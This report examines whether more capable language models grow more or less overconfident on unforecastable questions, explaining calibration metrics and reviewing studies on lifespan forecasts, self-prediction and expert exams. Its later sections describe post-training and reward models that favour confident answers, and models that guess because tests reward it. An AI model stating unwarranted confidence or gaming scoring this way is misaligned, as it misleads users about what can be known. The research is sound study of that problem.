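# Whether more capable language models become more or less overconfident on unforecastable questions

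## What makes a question unforecastable, and how overconfidence is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about the future, such as how long a sick parent may live or whether house prices will fall next year. Nobody can reliably answer some of these questions in advance. A careful adviser gives the odds or a wide range, or admits that nobody knows, while an overconfident one gives a single definite answer. Researchers disagree about whether language models become more or less overconfident on such questions as they grow more capable. They disagree partly because they use "overconfident" and "more capable" in several senses, and a result that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

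In this report, a question is unforecastable if no one, using the information available at the time, can do much better than a base rate (how often such things happen in similar cases) or a broad range.

### Uncertainty that knowledge removes, and uncertainty that it doesn't

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and remains however much one learns. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili should answer fifty-fifty both times. Looking up the word would show that it means head, but the uncertainty about the coin would remain.

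The line between forecastable and unforecastable questions is less firm than the example suggests, since a coin in the air obeys Newton's laws. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time, close to the 51% predicted by a physical model of wobbling coins. For one person, the same-side figure was 60%. Someone who sees which side faces up before a toss can therefore predict the result slightly better than someone who doesn't.

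In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) imagines two men drawing from an urn of red and black balls. The chance of drawing red is 50% for the man who knows only that both colours are present, and 75% for the man who knows that there are three red balls to every black one. By the same reasoning, a man who knew everything about the draw would be certain of the result, and probability would disappear. Knight resisted that conclusion and argued that some indeterminacy in the world is real. Forecasters don't need to settle whether he was right. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) offer engineers a working rule, under which uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not.

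In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one can collect. Young constructs a case with two locations and a hidden fair coin flip. The answer at location 1 always equals the flip, while the answers at location 0 are random and unrelated to it. A forecaster who has to predict the answer at location 1 is uncertain only because they don't know the flip. A single observation at location 1 would settle the question, but a million observations at location 0 would leave the forecaster at 50%. This matters for language models because developers have usually improved them partly by training them on more text, and no amount of general text about a disease contains the scan that would narrow down one patient's prognosis.

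Whether a question is unforecastable depends on the date and on what anyone could find out at the time, not on what a particular model has learned. The weather in Paris a week ahead was close to unforecastable in 1800 and is much less so now.

### Three kinds of unforecastable question

Some unforecastable questions have known odds. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, though nobody can predict a particular flip. No doctor can name the year in which a healthy forty-year-old will die, but life tables give the approximate probability of death at each age. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that uses such tables to check the confidence of language models. Knight reserves the word "risk" for cases like these, in which the distribution of outcomes across similar instances is known, either by calculation,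 as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires.

Other questions have no stable odds, such as when the current boom will end or whether a particular government will fall this year. Knight calls this "uncertainty" in the strict sense, and attributes it to the difficulty of finding a group of similar cases when the situation is close to unique. Keynes (1937) draws a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*. He puts roulette on the mild side of it, along with life expectancy, which is "only slightly uncertain", but of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years he writes, "We simply do not know." One can estimate the bias of a bent coin by tossing it many times, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the estimate is of little use if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. Similarly, past booms are some guide to the present one, provided that the underlying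 conditions have not changed.

Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases. Knight was less strict, arguing that nothing is wholly unique, so a forecaster who loosens the definition enough can always find a class of comparable cases. For him, the difference between an insurable hazard and a one-off judgment was one of degree, and even true uncertainties showed some regularity in bulk. Much of the later evidence depends on that regularity. If a model gives a 70% chance of a coup and no coup happens, that single outcome doesn't show whether 70% was sensible. But if the model gives a 70% chance to each of a thousand assorted political events and only 450 happen, its probabilities were too high.

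Other questions have a fixed answer that nobody knows yet, such as what dark matter consists of or whether an open conjecture in mathematics is true. The uncertainty about them is entirely epistemic. They are awkward to use in tests because they stop being unforecastable once somebody solves them, and a model that then answers confidently may have learned of a solution that the answer key doesn't include.

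All of these differ from hard but knowable questions, such as the meaning of "kichwa" or nearly everything in a university exam, which have answers that someone better informed would know. A model that has learned more should become more confident on knowable questions, because it will be right more often, but its confidence about the coin should not change. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on coins and booms, and a model's average calibration over a mixed set of questions can improve while its calibration on the unforecastable ones gets worse.

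What counts as a good answer also depends on the type of question. When the odds are known, a good answer states them. "I don't know" is true of a coin toss, but it leaves out the odds, which are the only useful information available. Leaving them out matters more for a lifespan, because people plan pensions around the distribution of lifespans. When there are no stable odds, it is reasonable to abstain, or to give a broad range or a base rate and say that it is rough. But Keynes observed that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had calculated the odds anyway, so abstaining often leaves the person who asked to make the guess. For an unsolved problem, a good answer says that nobody knows, and perhaps which way the evidence leans.

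A single probability cannot carry all of this. Take a coin that is certainly fair, and a second coin about which one knows nothing, so that every bias $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the chance of heads comes out the same for both, because for the unknown coin

$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair and one who knows nothing about its bias both start by giving heads a probability of 1/2. Their forecasts should differ only once they see evidence. After ten heads in a row, the first should still say 1/2, while the second should have moved to 11/12. If a chatbot answers only "50%", its user can't tell which situation they are in, so the chatbot also needs to explain that in words.

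### Measuring overconfidence

The measures below apply to stated confidence, the number or phrase in a model's answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. Stated confidence can differ from the probabilities the model computes internally for each next piece of text.

A forecaster is calibrated if confidence matches frequency: of all the answers given with confidence $c$, a share $c$ turn out right. Overconfidence is the average gap in one direction. For $N$ questions, with $c_i$ the confidence in the chosen answer to question $i$ and $a_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, Michael and colleagues define it, following earlier work in psychology, as

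$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i .$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Many papers report a different number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and averages the sizes of the gaps:

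$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| ,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The bars around the difference discard its sign, so, as Michael and colleagues note, ECE does not distinguish too much confidence from too little. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it says 90%, and also right 80% of the time when it says 70%, with equal numbers of each. Its ECE is 0.10 and its overconfidence is zero. A paper which reports that ECE rose with model size has not yet shown that larger models are more overconfident.

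The Brier score works on single forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p - y)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of the event is $q$. The expected score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the lowest expected score a forecaster can achieve. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. For a fair coin $q$ is 0.5, so a forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, with no penalty. One who says 90% for heads has an expected score of $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.41$. The extra 0.16 is the penalty, $(0.9 - 0.5)^2$.

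That holds only on average. On a single toss, the overconfident forecaster does better half the time, scoring 0.01 against 0.25. Over ten tosses, a forecaster who calls heads at 90% each time still scores better whenever eight or more land heads, which happens about once in eighteen tries. A small set of unforecastable questions can therefore easily give the more overconfident model the better score.

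The same formula shows how much a little extra information improves the expected score. The edge that Bartoš and colleagues found, 50.8% instead of 50%, lowers the score by 0.008 squared, or about 0.00006. For practical purposes, the coin remains unforecastable even to someone who sees which side faces up before the toss. The improvement is much larger in Knight's urn, from 0.25 for the man who doesn't know the proportions to 0.19 for the man who does.

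A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and whose figures also match the frequencies, is just as well calibrated and far more useful. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the first (lower is better). On an unforecastable question, the extra knowledge that made the second forecaster better doesn't exist. The base rate is then the best possible forecast, and a forecaster who gives more confident answers is claiming knowledge they don't have.

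A worse score doesn't necessarily mean more overconfidence. The questions may be harder, which raises the lowest expected score a forecaster can achieve. Or the forecaster may be underconfident. Someone who says 50% about events that happen 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a calibrated forecaster. This 0.16 penalty is the same as the overconfident coin-caller's. Distinguishing underconfidence from overconfidence requires looking at confidence and frequency separately.

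Questions about quantities, such as a date or a price, call for ranges. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,\bigr],$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the range, $y_i$ is the outcome, and the bracket counts 1 if the outcome lies inside. If a forecaster's 90% ranges catch only 60% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident. One can also check a single quantile: about 90% of outcomes should fall below the value that a forecaster marks as the 90th percentile. A range can fail because it is too narrow, or because it is wide enough but sits in the wrong place, and the overall coverage figure does not separate the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over all cases, from conditional coverage, which holds for each type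 of case. A model whose 90% ranges catch every outcome on easy questions and 80% on unforecastable ones can reach 90% overall, and look fine.

Coverage ignores how far off a miss was, and a forecaster can reach 100% by giving absurdly wide ranges. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) deals with both problems. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome being at most $z$, and let $y$ be what happened. Then

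$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2 \, dz .$$

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, describe the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the Brier score added up over every threshold. Each threshold tests the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at most 1, at most 2, and so on along the whole number line. If the forecaster names one value with certainty, CRPS equals the distance between that value and the outcome.

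Suppose a boom is equally likely to end at any time in the next ten years. A forecaster who assigns equal probability to every date in that period has an expected CRPS of 1.67 years. A forecaster who gives only the best single date, five years from now, has an expected CRPS of 2.5 years, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Scoring a forecast at one threshold can hide large differences that scoring it at all thresholds would reveal. Two forecasters might both give a 50% chance that the boom ends within five years, while one puts the 90th percentile at nine years and the other at sixty. Their Brier scores on the five-year question are identical, but their CRPS will usually differ a great deal, because only CRPS depends on the rest of the distribution. Merrill and colleagues collect five percentiles from each model, from the 10th to the 90th, and break the score down with the pinball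 loss, which scores one percentile at a time. For the percentile at level $\tau$, the loss for a stated value $x$ is $\tau(y - x)$ if the outcome $y$ is higher and $(1-\tau)(x - y)$ if it is lower. At the 90th percentile, the loss is therefore 0.1 per unit of overshoot and 0.9 per unit of undershoot. An overshoot has to be very large to produce a large loss, as it is in some epidemic forecasts.

### What "more capable" can mean

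A base language model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. A reasoning model has had further reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training rewards a correct final answer, whether or not the steps are valid.

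One model can be more capable than another because it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), because it has had more training, or because its users let it reason for longer. Researchers who compare models from many companies often know little about these factors, so they use a composite index instead. Merrill and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on standard benchmarks into one number. The models they analyse score between 114 and 155.

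Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that models with high index scores also tend to be newer and to differ in architecture and post-training, so a correlation between the index and overconfidence does not identify the cause. Most of their experiments also set reasoning models to minimal effort, so a model that owes part of its high score to long reasoning may be answering without it. For a cleaner comparison within one family, they give the same series to four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to forecast. These are the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each as a base model and after post-training. This separates the effect of size from that of post-training, though post-training still includes both learning from human ratings and everything else Meta did at that stage.

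## The view that calibration improves with capability

The case for expecting better calibration from better models begins with how developers train a base model. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. Suppose that sentences about a coin toss continue with "heads" a share $q$ of the time and with "tails" otherwise. If the model gives "heads" a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

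$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With a fair coin, a model that gives "heads" 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has an average penalty of 1.20. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so it pushes the probabilities towards the real frequencies.

A more capable model has also learned more base rates. A small model may have learned little more about lifespan than that people tend to die old. A larger one may have learned how life expectancy differs between men and women, how it changes for someone who has already reached 80, and perhaps the life tables themselves. The base rate is the best forecast for an unforecastable question, so a model that knows more base rates should give better forecasts. A more capable model has also read more failed predictions about recessions and elections, and could learn from them how often confident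 predictions fail.

The weak point in this view is the step from predicting text to predicting the world. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write more about plane crashes than about safe landings. They also state guesses as facts. When a model predicts the text after "How sure are you?", it predicts what a person would answer, and people are often too sure. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model with well-calibrated probabilities about text also has well-calibrated probabilities about lifespans and booms.

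### Larger models on exam questions

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), found that T5, then among the largest public models, answered questions accurately but gave probabilities that matched its accuracy poorly. The view that calibration improves with capability comes mainly from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

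Their main test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options from large collections such as BIG Bench and MMLU. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The letters matter because a model that has to write out its answer may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither figure measures its confidence that the answer is Washington. With letters, the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions that were hard for them. In almost all cases, the ECE fell as the models grew. It also fell when the prompt included a few solved examples.

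Kadavath and colleagues then had the models answer trivia, arithmetic and programming questions and judge whether their own answers were true or false. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The researchers concluded that the ability to check an answer was improving faster than the ability to produce one. If that continued, more capable models would become better judges of their own reliability.

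A third experiment tested whether a model can predict, before answering, that it will get a question right. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions the predictions were very well calibrated, and the smallest models had larger errors than the biggest. The predictions also responded sensibly to new information. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model put the chance that it knew the answer at 18%. The figure rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question.

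Calibration generalized less well to new kinds of task. A model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident elsewhere, and its confidence was uniformly low on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates success from failure. It is the probability that the model is more confident on a randomly chosen question it gets right than on a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The trivia-trained model scored 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on the last-word test. Training on more kinds of task helped, but on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, the trivia-trained model was underconfident and the more broadly trained one was overconfident.

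When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples didn't fix this. This makes it harder to extend the researchers' other results to unforecastable questions, because "none of the above" differs from "nobody knows" but also requires a model to reject every definite answer on offer.

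These results also leave open what a finished assistant will tell someone who asks how long they will live. They show that larger base models have better-calibrated probabilities about exam questions. Nearly all the questions were hard but knowable, and the probabilities came from inside the network rather than from the models' stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues warned that post-training would upset the base models' calibration. The researchers also acknowledged that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

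### A test with known odds

LifeEval, the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, comes much closer to that situation. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability.

For a guess of $k$ years and an allowed error of $r$ years, the probability for a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$ is

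$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr).$$

Here $q_i(s)$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies before the next birthday, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Each term in the sum is therefore the probability of dying at exactly age $i$.

In the paper's sample question, an American man has lived to at least 25. The sample answer guesses that he will die at 78 and gives a 35% chance that this is within five years of the truth. The guess succeeds if he dies at any age from 73 to 83. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, of every 100,000 boys born, 97,963 are alive at 25, 64,379 at 73 and 35,557 at 84. The true probability is

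$$\frac{64{,}379 - 35{,}557}{97{,}963} = 29.4\%,$$

so the answer is overconfident by 5.6 percentage points. A better guess was available too. Early deaths pull this man's life expectancy down to 76, but deaths are most concentrated in the mid-eighties, and a guess of 85 has a 34.7% chance of being within five years. The same table gives the figures for the other allowed errors.

| Allowed error | True chance for a guess of 78 | Best guess | True chance for the best guess |
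|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

A model's score on a question is the true probability that its guess is correct, so luck doesn't affect the score. A model that always made the best possible guess would average 56.8% over the whole test.

Michael and colleagues gave the test to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They classed five as reasoning models and six as chat models, and instructed all eleven to reason briefly before answering.

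| | Average score | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | −0.7 | 0.037 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | +13.7 | 0.150 |

The scores on LifeEval are nearly equal because almost any sensible age is close to the best guess, and extra knowledge can't raise a score above the ceiling. This makes the difference in confidence unusually easy to interpret, whereas on an ordinary exam a model can become less overconfident simply by getting more answers right, without changing its confidence. On the study's logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, for example, Llama 3.1 70B was right 38% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of almost 100%. Overconfidence fell from 51 points to 4, although DeepSeek-R1 was the more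 confident model. On LifeEval, the reasoning models scored only 1.4 points higher than the chat models but stated 13 points less confidence, so nearly all the improvement came from lower confidence.

The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to the question. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the most overconfident model in the group, averaged 80% confidence, and its confidence hardly changed whether the allowed error was one year or twenty.

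The models may have memorised the life tables. To check, Michael and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning behind each answer. It found strong evidence of memorisation in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the 692 questions where Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of using the tables, its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, a chat model, on 706 such questions. Good calibration here therefore did not require recalling the tables. Recalling them would also fit the optimistic view, which predicts that capable models will know the relevant base rates. But no such table exists for the end of a boom, and only forecasting tournaments can test questions of that kind.

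LifeEval provides the best direct evidence for this view on unforecastable questions, but it does not show which aspect of capability was responsible. The five reasoning models were trained differently from the chat models and were also generally newer. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as its chat model V3, and R1's stated confidence was 57%, compared with 64% for V3. This suggests that the later training mattered more than scale in that pair.

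### Where the lifespan data count against it

The averages hide how overconfident the models were on the least predictable questions. When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, more than three times the true probability of 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which allowed an error of up to twenty years, they were underconfident, stating an average of 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

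Most of this came from the chat models. Michael and colleagues calculated the slope at which overconfidence grew as the best achievable score fell. A slope of 0 means a model lowers its confidence exactly as much as it should, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't lower it at all. The slope averaged 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models, which were more capable. A rough extrapolation to a question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right gives over 40 points of overconfidence for the chat models and about 7 for the reasoning models.

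A comparison of two sizes of one model is less favourable to the view. The study tested the post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model guessed ages slightly better than the smaller one, but the increase in confidence was greater than the increase in score. On all five of the other question sets, which consist of knowable questions, the larger model was less overconfident.

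| Question set | Overconfidence of Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Overconfidence of Llama 3.1 70B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LifeEval (age at death) | +11.5 | +18.5 |
| True-or-false trivia | +16.7 | +12.0 |
| Science trivia | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Logic puzzles | +55.1 | +51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | +1.7 | −6.1 |
| Spotting false answers | +19.1 | +11.6 |

This result would be expected if size mainly adds knowledge, which helps with trivia but not with a stranger's date of death. But two models are limited evidence, and the result is not robust. On answers that showed no sign of the life tables, the 70-billion-parameter model was overconfident by 7.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model by 8.8. That comparison is inconclusive because those answers came from different questions for each model, and the larger model's questions were easier.

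### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in language models. They favour a largely statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

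Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a forecaster faces equal numbers of easy questions, answered correctly 90% of the time, and hard ones, answered correctly 10% of the time, and judges which type a question is correctly three times in four. When a question seems easy, the calibrated confidence is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$. When it seems hard, the calibrated confidence is 30%. Exactly 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, and 30% of those given with 30% confidence. But on the questions that are actually hard, average confidence is $0.75 \times 30\% + 0.25 \times 70\% = 40\%$, which is 30 points too high. On the easy ones it is 60%, which is 30 points too low.

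If a researcher tests a model only on very hard questions, any overconfidence they find may be due more to the choice of questions than to a special fault in the model. This applies to many unforecastable questions, because any specific answer to them is very likely to be wrong.

The statistical account explains less of the LifeEval result than it would of a trivia quiz, however. My imaginary forecaster

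 had to guess how hard each question was, whereas every LifeEval question states the allowed error. A model that reads "within 1 year" has all the information it needs to lower its confidence. Michael and colleagues also think that noise is only part of the story, since a fallible adviser lacks relevant knowledge without being aware of lacking it. Whatever the cause, somebody who asks for a specific year gets an answer with too much confidence attached.

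### Predicting their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models' forecasts of their own performance. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one before attempting it. The models then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT families showed no trend.

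Most models did better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Claude was again the exception, improving from a low starting level. If capability alone improved self-assessment, all three families should have improved. A trend in only one suggests that something in how Anthropic trains its models matters. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its confidence.

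A second experiment bears on the claim that better models make better use of base rates. The models received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that paid \$1 for a correct solution and cost \$1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one, and the models saw the result of every job they accepted. By the ninth offer, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and learned to accept only about half the offers, which raised its profits. Nine jobs is a small sample, but the models could see the base rate in their results and none fully adopted it.

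In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which were allowed to reason at length, worked through about 500 software repairs. Each repair could take up to 70 steps, and the models estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. To the researchers' surprise, reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

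This seems to contradict LifeEval, where reasoning models were far ahead, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. A lifespan question has a well-documented base rate that a model can work out from population statistics. No published table gives a model's chance of fixing a particular bug, and each step of the repair produces more code that looks like progress. The strong LifeEval results may therefore depend on the odds being easy to look up or reconstruct, which would make them weaker evidence about booms and coups.

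### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how confidence has changed over successive models on hard but knowable questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 2,500 expert-level questions with definite answers. They ask each model for an answer and a confidence level, and report a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, so the results aren't directly comparable with the LifeEval figures.

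In the August 2025 update of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top model answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50. By late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% correctly, with an error of 39. The table below also includes some earlier models. Its last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give the highest average confidence consistent with both figures.

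| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Top model, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

The error has fallen by more than half since GPT-4o, which fits the optimistic view. However, greater accuracy could account for the whole improvement between GPT-4o and the top model, with no drop in confidence. A model that gave 93% confidence on every question would show nearly the same fall, from an error of 90 with GPT-4o's accuracy to 38 with the top model's. GPT-5 is different, because its figures rule out an average confidence above about 75%.

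Models of equal ability can also differ widely in calibration. Two models on the November 2026 leaderboard scored 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The first can't have averaged more than about 67% confidence. Good calibration was evidently possible at that level of capability, but not guaranteed.

The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates the early errors. They accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had got wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model answered a thousand questions with 80% confidence and got 200 wrong, it would appear 80 points overconfident on a test of only those 200. Later models were not used in the selection, so some of the decline since then would have happened even if their confidence had not changed. Mistakes in the answer key hide some of the decline by making strong models look more overconfident, because confident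 correct answers are then marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on this exam, as a measure of overconfidence, among the six tests in its index of risky model behaviour. The measure is reasonable for knowable questions, and miscalibration on them should keep falling as models learn more, since a model that is right 80% of the time can be at most 20 percentage points overconfident. Learning more does not limit overconfidence in this way on unforecastable questions. Even the best guess about the year in which a 25-year-old man will die, give or take a year, will be right only one time in ten, so a model can become better calibrated about it only by expressing less confidence.

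## The view that post-training and reasoning make models commit to answers

According to a second view, the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it express more confidence, whether or not that is warranted. The base model's probabilities may well be sensible, but developers then train it on human ratings, choose between versions by benchmark scores, and train it again on problems with checkable answers. At each stage, a definite answer tends to score higher than an honest admission that nobody knows.

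### Raters who prefer assurance

In the usual procedure, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. A rater can look up the capital of France, but nobody can yet check an answer about when a boom will end, so tone and detail are likely to influence the choice more.

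Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose an assured answer over an equally good hedged one 60% of the time. Reward models usually treat the odds that one answer beats another as $e^{r_1 - r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, so the assured answer earns $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ more. The language model's training then seeks the highest reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each answer $y$ the probability

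$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a typical value, the odds in favour of the assured answer become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Raters who preferred assurance 60% of the time would have produced a model that sounds assured 98% of the time.

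In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng, Huang and colleagues looked for this bias. According to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they found that reward models often favour high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct, which trains the language model to be overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also describe work by Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) on "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences learns to ignore alternative answers that may be correct. The calculation above shows how that could happen.

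### Why guessing wins

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, and suppose that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $L$ points. Answering then earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)L ,$$

while "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worthwhile whenever

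$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Points lost for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for a 10% guess | Average score for an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess that could be right scores better on average than a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right stops being worthwhile once a wrong answer loses more than a ninth of a point. The best guess of a 25-year-old man's age at death has roughly a 10% chance of being within a year. If the test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model that answers "85" scores about 0.1 points on average, while a model that explains why nobody can know scores zero.

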